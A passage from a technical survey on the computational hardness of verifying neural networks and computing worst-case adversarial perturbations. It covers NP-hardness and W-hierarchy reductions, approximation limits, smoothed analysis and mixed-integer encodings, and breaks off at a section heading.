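Changing the norm does not make the general problem easy either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a one-hidden-layer network without biases gives a positive output for some input. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, whatever the norm and radius. An algorithm that found the worst input in Euclidean balls, or in balls of any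 other norm, would therefore answer the NP-hard question. The paper also has theorems for every norm exponent p, but these concern the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change, rather than the worst input in a ball.

### One input and four units per layer

Even a single input between 0 and 1 can store a whole assignment of true and false values in its digits. Froese and colleagues use this to prove NP-hardness for networks with one input and unlimited depth. The early layers extract the digits one after another, and the later layers check whether the assignment satisfies a logical formula. The layers in their construction become wider as the formula grows, whereas Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use only four units per layer in the preprint *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*.

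They write the input in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (0, 1, 1, 0), which satisfies the example formula of the previous section, has the digits 3, 1, 1, 3 and becomes the input

3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 3/256 = 215/256.

In the base-4 code, every valid input lies either between ¼ and ½ or between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can equal 1 up to ½, rise to 3 between ½ and ¾, and stay there, so it reads the first digit correctly on all valid inputs. Binary digits would not work, because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output is continuous. Subtracting the first base-4 digit from 4x leaves the number formed by the remaining digits, and the next layers can repeat the procedure. One unit stores the input while another records which clauses the assignment violates. After reading a digit, the network puts it back at the end of the number,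 so the stored input returns to its original value before the next clause is checked. The depth grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

Inputs that are not valid codes cause the same problem as the fractional inputs in the 3-SAT proof. To exclude them, Bournez and colleagues use a function F that removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise outputs 1. Since F(1) = 1, an input that fails the test once stays at 1. After n rounds, the result is 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ valid codes. F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε′. The ramps create false zeros, but each lies very close to a shorter code. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits to produce a proper assignment. A fourth unit carries the result of this test to the end, where the network adds it to the number of violated clauses. The final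 output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ for every input if it is not. An adversary who maximises the negative of this output therefore solves 3-SAT.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* uses a growth factor of 16 per digit in one step of its error estimate, but the slopes in the same proof give 32. The bound still holds for 3-SAT formulas because errors in the stored input grow by a factor of only 4 per digit, and the factor of 32 does not compound.

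The construction needs extreme precision. For n variables and m clauses, the ramps have width

ε′ = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)).

With four variables and three clauses this is 4^(−46), or about 2 × 10^(−28). If the input is an ordinary 32-bit number, it has at most 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can try them all. The result therefore holds only for exact arithmetic, or at least for precision that grows with the size of the formula. The proofs that use networks with many inputs don't have this limitation, because their worst-case inputs can have coordinates 0 and 1.

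At width 1, the network's output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs and either never falls or never rises as this sum grows, so evaluating the network where the sum is largest and where it is smallest is enough to find the worst case. For widths 2 and 3, it is not known whether the problem is hard when inputs can take any value in the interval, although Bournez and colleagues prove hardness at width 3 if the adversary may choose only valid codes.

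Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, also reach width 4, using a different construction with four inputs instead of one. Their network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one step at a time, and its fourth unit permanently flags any input whose simulation reads an invalid digit. Their results matter for controllers and other systems that apply the same network repeatedly. If the number of repetitions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, deciding whether some starting point in a box leads to a given outcome is NP-complete. With no limit on the repetitions, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases.

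### Few ReLUs

The search through all on/off patterns takes at most 2^k linear programs for a network with k ReLUs, or about a million for 20 ReLUs. Only the ReLUs that switch inside the perturbation box need to count towards the exponent. We can go through the units layer by layer, keeping a list of regions in which all earlier units have a fixed state. In each region, the input to the next ReLU is a linear function, so two linear programs find its largest and smallest values. If both values have the same sign, the unit's state is fixed throughout the region. Otherwise we split the region in two. If u of the k ReLUs take both signs somewhere in the box, the list never has more than 2^u regions, and the whole search needs at most (2k + 1) × 2^u linear programs. A network with thousands of ReLUs can therefore be easy to search when ε is so small that few of them switch. This procedure gives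 an upper bound on the complexity in terms of these unstable units, but Bournez and colleagues list that complexity as an open problem, and it remains to be seen how far the bound can be improved.

### Few inputs

With few inputs, most of the 2^k on/off patterns of k ReLUs cannot occur. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so finding the worst-case perturbation takes at most 5,051 linear programs, rather than one for each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) conceivable patterns.

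Froese and colleagues extend the count to deeper networks. Inside each region of the first hidden layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions, so its units cut the region along straight lines again. If the second layer also has 100 ReLUs, each of the 5,051 pieces breaks into at most 5,051 smaller ones, for a total of about 25.5 million. In general, let n be the largest number of units in a hidden layer and let ℓ be the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the inputs. Listing all the regions and solving a linear program on each takes about

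n^((ℓ − 1)d)

steps, times a polynomial in the length of the written network. For fixed d and ℓ this is a polynomial, so the problem is in P.

With one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, the formula gives 10^4 for d = 2 and 10^40 for d = 20. The exact maximum number of regions is 5,051 for d = 2 and about 7 × 10^20 for d = 20. A computer that solved a million linear programs per second would finish the two-dimensional problem in five milliseconds but could need 22 million years for the 20-dimensional one. Depth also raises the exponent. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues tested have only five inputs, but they have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. These networks may have far fewer regions, but that does not follow from the formula.

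### Why a much faster method for few inputs is unlikely

A running time like n^d is polynomial for each fixed d, but a running time without d in the exponent of n would be better. For example, an algorithm that took 2^d × n² steps would need only about 10^10 steps for n = 100 and d = 20. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in ρ(d) × N^c steps, where N is the length of the input, ρ is any function of the parameter d, and c is a constant that does not depend on d. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete in general, but it is fixed-parameter tractable because an algorithm can solve it in (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial in N.

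Other problems seem to have no such algorithm. A clique is a set of nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. We can find a clique of k nodes among n by trying all sets of k nodes, which takes about n^k steps, but nobody knows a method whose exponent stays fixed as k grows. Theorists rank such problems in the W-hierarchy, whose levels are defined by asking whether we can switch on exactly k inputs of a bounded-depth logical circuit so that it outputs "true". In W[1], each path through the circuit has at most one gate with more than two inputs, in W[2] at most two, and so on. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a translation that keeps the new parameter below some function of the old one. Finding cliques is W[1]-hard. Most researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable, just as they believe that P differs from NP.

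The NP-hardness proofs cannot show W[1]-hardness in d, because they use a new input for every variable or node. Froese and colleagues therefore use one input for each member of the clique they are looking for. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask for a clique with one node of each colour. Each node receives a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The network adds up two kinds of spikes, each made of three ReLUs:

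- For each colour c, a spike of height 1 wherever the input x_c equals the number of a node of that colour.
- For each pair of colours r and s, a spike of height 1 wherever x_r + x_s equals the sum for two nodes joined by an edge.

Suppose a graph has two red nodes numbered 1 and 2, two green nodes numbered 4 and 8, and two blue nodes numbered 13 and 21. Its edges join 1 to 8, 1 to 13, and 8 to 13. The corresponding network has three inputs and 3 × (6 + 3) = 27 ReLUs. At the input (1, 8, 13), three node spikes and three edge spikes are at their peaks, so the output is 6. If we delete the edge between 8 and 13, the same input gives 5, and no input gives more.

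In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique with one node of each colour and at least 1 lower if it does not. Inputs between the whole numbers cannot raise this maximum, because the spikes are so narrow that when two node spikes are both positive, the corresponding edge spike is positive only if the edge exists. We can also confine the search to a box and rescale it to any ε as before. A fixed-parameter algorithm for finding the worst input would therefore also find these cliques in fixed-parameter time.

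Depth makes the problem harder in this ranking. With more hidden layers, a network can use its d inputs to choose d logical variables and then evaluate alternating layers of "and" and "or". Froese and colleagues use this to show that maximizing the output of an ℓ-layer network is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the number of inputs, so each added hidden layer raises the lower bound by one level.

A more precise lower bound needs a stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps, or with any other exponent that grows more slowly than n. It implies that P differs from NP and that no algorithm finds k-cliques with an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The reduction extends this limit to networks. Under the hypothesis, for any fixed depth, no algorithm finds the worst input in ρ(d) × N^√d steps, or with any other exponent that grows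 more slowly than d. Froese and colleagues call listing the regions essentially optimal in this sense. Their result allows for a method that halves the exponent, which would be very useful in practice, but not for one that removes d from it.

The hypothesis also limits how much we can speed up the pattern search for networks with few ReLUs. The 3-SAT network has 2n + m ReLUs, and by a standard result the hypothesis still holds if we measure the size of a 3-SAT instance by its variables plus its clauses. It would therefore still allow the 2^k in the pattern search to shrink to something like 1.5^k, but not to 2^√k.

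### Convex networks

If every weight after the first layer is at least 0, the output of a ReLU network is a convex function of its input, and the network is called input-convex. A single linear program can then minimise the output over a box. The program has a variable v for each ReLU, constrained to be at least 0 and at least the unit's weighted input. These constraints allow v to be too large, but increasing v never lowers the output, so in some optimal solution every v equals its ReLU's true output.

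Maximising the output of an input-convex network is NP-hard, because the Max-Cut network is input-convex. Convexity therefore makes a classifier easy to attack on examples of only one class. Suppose class B's lead over class A is a convex function of the input. The adversary can minimise this lead on an example of class B with one linear program, but maximising it on an example of class A may require solving Max-Cut. Both problems are convex only if the lead is linear.

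The norm does matter when maximising a convex network. A convex function reaches its maximum over any bounded set with flat sides, such as a box, at a corner. The ℓ1 ball of radius ε, where the absolute changes to all coordinates sum to at most ε, has only 2d corners. Each corner moves one coordinate up or down by ε, so 2d evaluations find the worst input. On the seven-cycle network with ε = ½ around the midpoint, all 14 corners give the value 1, so the maximum is 1, compared with 6 in the box. A box has 2^d corners, which is too many to check for images, but d = 20 takes only about a million evaluations, however many units the network has.

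For convex ReLU networks with few inputs, the Euclidean adversary is harder to compute than the box adversary because the Euclidean ball has no corners to check. Without biases, such a network is the maximum of linear functions a·x. Over a ball of radius ε around the origin, the maximum of each function is ε‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm from the linear case, so the worst value is ε times the largest ‖a‖*. For the Euclidean norm, this means finding the longest of a possibly huge number of vectors. Froese and colleagues report that this problem is NP-hard and that several groups proved it W[1]-hard in d in 2026.

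A quadratic classifier, or degree-2 polynomial threshold function, classifies an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The difficulty of finding its worst-case perturbation depends on the shape of the allowed region. Standard methods maximise a quadratic over a Euclidean ball in polynomial time, but maximising one over a box is NP-hard. For example, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges of a graph is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where it counts the cut edges. Maximising it therefore solves Max-Cut. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) nevertheless gives a polynomial-time training algorithm for these classifiers. The algorithm assumes that some quadratic classifier is robust at radius ε, and it guarantees robustness only at a radius smaller by a factor that grows roughly like √(log d).

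### Other activations, low precision and transformers

Leaky ReLU, a common variant, multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number a instead of setting them to 0. Two such units can reproduce an ordinary ReLU:

ReLU(z) = [leaky(z) + a × leaky(−z)] / (1 − a²).

Every hardness result for one hidden layer of ReLUs therefore also holds for leaky ReLUs, with twice as many units.

The proof extends to smooth activations because the 3-SAT network has a gap of at least 1 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), can be rescaled to log(1 + e^(Kz))/K, which is never below ReLU(z) and exceeds it by at most log 2/K, or about 0.69/K. If we replace all 11 ReLUs of the example network with this function and set K = 20, the errors add up to less than 0.39, too little to close the gap. For larger formulas, K only has to grow in proportion to the number of units. The same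 argument works for GELU and Swish, two activations common in recent networks, because both differ from ReLU by less than 0.3 everywhere before rescaling.

Tanh and the sigmoid function level off at both ends, so they need another construction. *Iterated Narrow Networks* covers them, along with nearly all other smooth activations in use, at width 6. Four units carry the numbers that the narrow ReLU network stores, which is possible because a smooth function is almost a straight line near any point where its slope is not zero. The other two units imitate one ReLU at a time. The theorem allows a tolerance δ, so the algorithm only has to distinguish networks with an output within δ of a target set from those with no output within 2δ of it. Exact questions about such activations involve exponentials of arbitrary numbers, and whether an algorithm can always answer them depends on unproved conjectures.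 The tolerance removes this difficulty, but the problem is still NP-complete.

The problem is still NP-hard for quantised networks, which store weights and activations with only a few bits. At every corner of the unit box, each hidden unit of the Max-Cut network outputs 0 or 1. The problem is therefore NP-hard even with one-bit inputs, one-bit activations and three weight values, as long as the output can represent whole numbers up to the number of edges. More complicated requirements can make quantised networks harder to verify than real-valued ones. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verification is PSPACE-hard if the requirements can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

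A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, alternates attention layers, which exchange information between the positions of a sequence, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. If we choose weights that make the attention layers output zero, only the feedforward layers affect the result, and one of them can be the Max-Cut network. Transformers also add each layer's input to its output, but two extra ReLUs per coordinate can cancel this. Finding the worst small change to the vectors that represent the input is therefore NP-hard for transformers with ReLU layers. This argument does not cover layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether their results for narrow networks extend to attention.

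Attacks on text usually replace words instead of shifting vectors, which leads to a different problem. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies whether a transformer accepts at least one input sequence, of any length. This is undecidable for the idealised transformers common in theoretical work. With fixed-precision arithmetic it becomes decidable, but it can still be NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose certificates may be exponentially long. An adversary who replaces words in a text of fixed length has finitely many options, and a successful replacement is a short certificate, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

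## Deciding whether an approximate answer is easier

Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always come close to the best answer. Whether the worst-case perturbation problem has one depends on what "close" means. The maximum of the seven-cycle network is 6. An algorithm with a guaranteed multiplicative factor of 0.9 must return a value between 5.4 and 6, and one with a guaranteed additive error of at most ½ must return a value between 5.5 and 6.5. We can also measure closeness in the input, by the perturbation radius. Suppose the network computes the wrong class's score and the correct class has a constant score of 5. The network's maximum over a box of radius ε around the clean input is 12ε, so the wrong class catches up at ε = 5/12, or about 0.42. A certified radius that is correct to within a factor of 2 must lie between 0.21 and 0.42.

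### A factor on the maximum output

Suppose an algorithm always returns at least a fixed fraction of the maximum and never more than the maximum. It must return 0 when the maximum is 0 and a positive number when the maximum is positive, so it decides whether the maximum is positive, even if the fraction is only a millionth.

For ReLU networks this decision is NP-hard. Suppose we add a second hidden layer with one unit, ReLU(N(x) − n/2 + ½), to the 3-SAT network N with n variables. The maximum over the unit box is then ½ if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 if it is not, so approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor would solve 3-SAT.

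One hidden layer is also enough if we remove the biases. The three-input clique network of the previous section has a maximum of 6 if its graph contains the clique and at most 5 if it does not. We first subtract 5 from the output. Then we add a fourth input y, multiply every bias in the hidden layer by y, and replace the −5 by −5|y|, which takes two more ReLUs. The output is now 0 at the origin and 1 at (1, 8, 13, 1). Since the network has no biases, its maximum over any box around the origin is positive. If we delete the edge between nodes 8 and 13, that maximum is 0.

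Froese and colleagues use this construction to show that having few inputs does not make approximation much easier either. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, approximating the maximum within any factor requires a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, as exact maximisation does. They credit the NP-hardness result to their earlier paper on injectivity and surjectivity.

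For a classifier, an adversarial example exists when the wrong class's lead can become positive. A multiplicative guarantee on the largest lead would preserve its sign and so answer the verification question exactly. The hardness result is therefore mostly about the sign of the maximum, but the cross-entropy loss, which is always positive, is also hard to approximate. In the two-class version of the 3-SAT network, the wrong class's largest lead is ½ for a satisfiable formula and at most −½ for an unsatisfiable one. Multiplying both scores by 20 changes no classification, but the largest lead becomes 10 or at most −10. The worst loss is then about 10 in the first case and below 0.00005 in the second, a ratio of more than 200,000. Larger multipliers give larger ratios, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the worst loss within a constant factor unless P = NP.

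### Max-Cut networks allow a constant factor

The Max-Cut network, whose maximum over the unit box is the size of the largest cut, only adds terms, so a crude approximation is trivial. If we set each input to 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, each edge has an even chance of being cut. The expected output is therefore half the number of edges, which is at least half the maximum. For the seven-cycle network, the expected output is 3.5.

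Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Give each node a unit vector instead of the value 0 or 1, and let an edge between nodes with vectors v and w contribute (1 − v·w)/2.
2. Choose the vectors that maximise the sum of these contributions. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that algorithms can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time.
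3. Draw a random plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) through the origin, and set the inputs on one side to 0 and the inputs on the other side to 1.

Any cut corresponds to assigning each vertex one of two opposite vectors, and its size equals the sum in step 2. The semidefinite program is therefore a relaxation, and its optimum is at least the size of the largest cut. In step 3, the plane separates two vectors at an angle of θ with probability θ/π. This probability is at least 0.878 times the edge's contribution to the sum, so the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the program's optimum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

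On the seven-cycle network, the best vectors lie in a plane with an angle of 6π/7, about 154 degrees, between neighbours. Seven such steps make exactly three full turns. Each edge contributes (1 + cos(π/7))/2, for an upper bound of

7(1 + cos(π/7))/2 ≈ 6.65.

The largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix gives the same bound, 6.65, which confirms that no other vectors give a higher value. The bound is loose, but the maximum of a Max-Cut network is a whole number, so it is at most 6. A random plane cuts each edge with probability 6/7, so the expected cut is 6. Since no cut is larger than 6, the method finds a worst input with probability 1. The maximum of a network with arbitrary weights need not be a whole number, so its bound can't be rounded down this way.

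Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for Max-Cut can guarantee more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the largest cut unless P = NP. Max-Cut networks are therefore hard to maximise to within 5%, even though they are simple and convex.

A guarantee on a score is also weaker than a guarantee on a classification. Suppose the correct class has a constant score of 5.5 and the seven-cycle network gives the score of the wrong class. On the worst input, the wrong class scores 6 and leads by ½. An algorithm that only guarantees a score of 0.878 × 6 ≈ 5.27 could miss every adversarial example, because 5.27 is below 5.5. Subtracting 5.5 and approximating the lead instead is no easier for any multiplicative factor, because the algorithm would still have to decide whether the maximum lead is positive.

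### The smallest perturbation that changes the class

An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, because every adversarial example is at least as far away as the nearest one. A certificate gives a lower bound. Guaranteeing that the bound is within a factor α of the true radius is equally hard for both, because multiplying or dividing by α converts one kind of bound into the other. For example, if the true radius is r₀ and a certified radius r is always between r₀/α and r₀, then αr is always between r₀ and αr₀.

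Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to approximate the smallest ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. They reduce from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain all n elements. Repeatedly taking the set with the most elements still missing uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better factor unless P = NP.

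The network has one input per set, and the clean input is all zeros. Setting an input to 1 means choosing that set, so the ℓ1 size of the perturbation, the sum of its changes, is the number of chosen sets. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, the network could check each element in the way that Katz and colleagues check a clause, by computing

1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain it).

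Applying ReLU to the total minus n − 1 gives a positive output only if the chosen sets cover everything.

Fractional inputs break this construction. With three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every cover needs two sets. If each input is slightly above ⅓, each element's value is slightly above ⅔, so the total exceeds 2 and the output is positive. This perturbation has an ℓ1 size of just over 1, whereas a real cover requires 2.

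With d sets, Weng and colleagues therefore pass each input u through

ReLU(u − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − u),

which is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d. The network then takes, for each element, the largest of these values among the sets that contain it, and outputs the smallest result over all elements. This output is positive exactly when the inputs above 1 − 1/d correspond to a cover. An adversary can save at most a fraction 1/d of each chosen set's cost, so the smallest perturbation has essentially 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover. For large d the two are almost equal, and an approximation of one is an approximation of the other.

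In the theorem's statement, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements, which leaves out the extra ReLUs needed to compute the maxima and minima. The hard instances of Set Cover need only polynomially many of these ReLUs, so counting them increases the logarithm by at most a constant factor. The theorem therefore holds with a smaller constant in front of the logarithm and still rules out every constant approximation factor. The maxima and minima also need more layers as the instances grow, and Froese and colleagues note that the result depends on an unbounded number of layers.

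A variation on the 3-SAT network excludes every factor with only two hidden layers. Let the first layer clip each input to the range from 0 to 1, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and let the second layer compute N from the clipped values. Choose a large number R and let the output be

N − n/2 + ½ + ReLU(x₁ − R).

The clean input is the midpoint of the unit box, where the output is negative. If the formula is satisfiable, changing every coordinate by ½ can make the output positive. If it is unsatisfiable, clipping keeps the first three terms at or below −½ everywhere, so the output can become positive only if x₁ rises by more than R. The smallest perturbation that makes the output positive, measured in the maximum norm, is therefore at most ½ if the formula is satisfiable and at least R if it is not. Since R can have as many digits as the formula has variables, an algorithm that approximated this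 smallest perturbation even to within an exponentially large factor could be used to solve 3-SAT.

### An additive error

The maximum of the 3-SAT network N is either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so an algorithm that approximates it with an additive error below ½ would solve 3-SAT. This result is weak for large formulas, because an error of ½ is negligible next to an output of n/2. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 would raise the error threshold to 500, but it would also raise the output by the same factor. Ruling out an error that is a fixed percentage of the output requires a difference between the two cases that grows with the network.

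A reduction that creates such a difference is called a gap reduction. It starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas where no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The same holds for any percentage above 87.5%. This limit is natural because a random assignment makes all three literals of a clause false with probability ⅛, so it satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. The network N cannot transfer the gap because, below its threshold, the maximum does not reliably show how many clauses are violated.

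A network with four ReLUs per clause can. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report by a single author that has not been through peer review, adds up the following expression over all clauses:

⅔ [ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU(q − ⅓).

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the clause's literal values and q is their average. At a corner of the box, a clause with k true literals gets k/3 from the first three units. If k is at least 1, the fourth unit subtracts (k − 1)/3. Every satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓, however many of its literals are true, and every violated clause contributes 0.

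Fractional inputs cannot do better than corners. Since |qᵢ − ½| is the distance of the corresponding variable from ½, we can rewrite a clause's contribution as

⅓ (the sum of the three distances from ½) − ½ + min(q, ⅓).

Round any input to the nearest corner, then move back. Moving a variable by δ away from 0 or 1 lowers the first term by δ/3 and raises q by at most δ/3, so no clause gains anything. If u* is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied, the maximum over the box is therefore

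(m − u*)/3.

For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, this gives a network with 32 ReLUs and a maximum of 7/3.

Håstad's theorem implies that it is NP-hard to tell whether the maximum is m/3 or at most 0.9 × m/3. For 6,000 clauses, these values are 2,000 and 1,800. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below m/60, which is 5% of the larger value. Bournez and colleagues transfer a gap from the same kind of problem to their networks with one input and four units per layer.

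### Adding noise to the weights

Unlike trained networks, the hard networks have carefully chosen weights. If the hardness depended on exact coincidences between those weights, a little random noise might remove it. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose the instance, adding slight random noise to its numbers, and measuring the average running time over the noise. It helped explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst-case running time.

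The weights and biases of the gap network lie between −1 and 1. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to each of them, then clips the results to the range from −2 to 2 and rounds them so that an algorithm can read them. The question is whether the maximum stays on the same side of a threshold halfway between the two cases, which is m/60, or about 0.017m, from each.

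Changing a weight or bias in the hidden layer by some amount changes the output by at most twice that amount anywhere in the box. The limits for all weights and biases add up to at most 23m. The average absolute size of the noise is about 0.0004, so on average the output moves by at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin. The bound is a sum of many independent terms, so it is very unlikely to be far from its average, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

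An exact verifier that was fast on average for every such noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. Soltanalian's theorem rules out such a verifier unless all of NP is contained in BPP, the class of yes/no questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Most complexity theorists think BPP is very unlikely to contain all of NP.

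The gap has to grow with the number of weights, or the combined effect of the noise would eventually exceed it. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which the bound failed to protect the answer in half of the trials. That level stayed close to 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one did.

The report acknowledges substantial use of large language models to explore the proof and draft the text. This is another reason for caution, though the formula for the maximum and the noise estimate are short enough to check by hand. The theorem covers noisy versions of networks that an adversary has designed. It does not predict how long a verifier takes on a network trained on real data, whose weights differ from those of the designed networks by far more than a small amount of noise.

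### Small ε and the Lipschitz constant

An additive guarantee is easy to obtain when the network's output cannot change much inside the perturbation set. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, its fastest rate of change. Within distance ε of the clean input x, the output is at most f(x) + Lε, so f(x) estimates the maximum with an additive error of at most Lε, without any search. This is consistent with the hardness results for small ε, because the rescaled networks used to prove them are steep enough to keep Lε from shrinking.

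Any upper bound on L can replace L in this argument. A quick way to get one is to multiply the largest possible growth rates of the layers. In the seven-cycle network, each hidden unit changes by at most 2 when no input changes by more than 1, and the output adds up 14 units, so L is at most 2 × 14 = 28 in the maximum norm. For ε = 0.01, this bound limits the output to 0.28, while the true maximum is 0.12. If the correct class has a constant score of 5, the bound certifies the classifier for every ε below 5/28, or about 0.18, although the classifier is robust up to 0.42.

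For this network, L is exactly 12, twice its largest cut. L is twice the largest cut for every Max-Cut network, because such a network is convex and grows in proportion to the distance from a clean input whose coordinates are all equal, so it reaches its fastest growth moving away from that input. Computing L exactly in the maximum norm is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and Håstad's limit of 16/17 also applies to L. Froese and colleagues prove that exact computation is NP-hard for every ℓp norm.

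For general networks, approximation is much harder. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, study how fast a network's output can change within a given region of inputs, measured in the ℓ1 or maximum norm. They show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of s^c for any constant c below 1, where s is the length of the network's written description. Any factor such an algorithm could guarantee must therefore grow almost as fast as s.

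For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant L within any multiplicative factor unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove this by applying one more ReLU to the output of a bias-free network with one hidden layer. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and L = 0. Otherwise L is positive, so any multiplicative approximation would distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard. A fast upper bound on L can still be useful for a particular network, but it is not guaranteed to be close to the true value.

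### Checking the gap on one network

For a given network, an attack gives a lower bound A on the maximum and a relaxation gives an upper bound U, so neither bound is off by more than U − A. This guarantee doesn't require a general theorem about approximation. On the seven-cycle network, an attack that finds the corner (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) gives A = 6, and the semidefinite program gives U ≈ 6.65.

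Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack and relaxation can together keep this difference small on all networks. Suppose that U − A were always below m/30 on Soltanalian's gap networks. If the formula is satisfiable, U is at least m/3, so A would be above 3m/10. If no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses, the maximum is at most 3m/10, so A could not be above it. Comparing A with 3m/10 would therefore distinguish the two cases in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

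Both methods may still be accurate on a particular network. Weng and colleagues report that, on small networks, their fast certified radii were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact ones, even though their theorem rules out guaranteeing any constant factor in general. But when A and U are far apart, one cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether the attack missed a worse input or the relaxation was loose. Finding out requires a tighter bound, a better attack or an exact solver.

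## Computing the exact worst case

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but not finding the exact worst input of a particular one. Trying all 2^k on/off patterns of k ReLUs is exact but takes too long when k is large, so practical solvers try to discard many patterns at once. Researchers call a solver a complete verifier if, given enough time, it either finds an input that reaches a given threshold or proves that there is none.

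### From a network to a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. We can turn a ReLU network and a perturbation box into such a program and solve it as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of every ReLU over the box.
2. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, so replace it by z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off, so replace it by 0.
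3. For every other ReLU, call the output y, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M⁺a and y ≤ z + M⁻(1 − a), where M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l.
4. Maximise the network's output under these constraints, with a general mixed-integer solver or with a branch-and-bound method written for networks.

The inequalities in step 3 force y to equal ReLU(z). If a = 1, they give y = z, which is possible only for z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they give y = 0, which is possible only for z ≤ 0.

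The simplest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which works layer by layer and assumes that all terms of a weighted sum take their worst values at once. In the seven-cycle network, the input of every ReLU is a difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so l = −1 and u = 1. These bounds are exact, but the bound one layer later is loose. Interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs of a pair output 1 at once, although at least one of them is always 0, so it gives an upper bound of 14 on the network's output when the true maximum is 6. Solving two linear programs per unit gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

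Tight bounds matter because a solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. In this relaxation, y can be as large as

M⁺(z + M⁻) / (M⁺ + M⁻).

With M⁺ = M⁻ = 1, the two ReLUs of a pair can reach, in the relaxation, (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2, which sum to 1 for every z. This bounds the seven-cycle network's output by 7. If we set both constants to 10, the encoding would still be correct, but each pair could contribute 10 and the bound would be 70.

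### Branch and bound on the seven-cycle network

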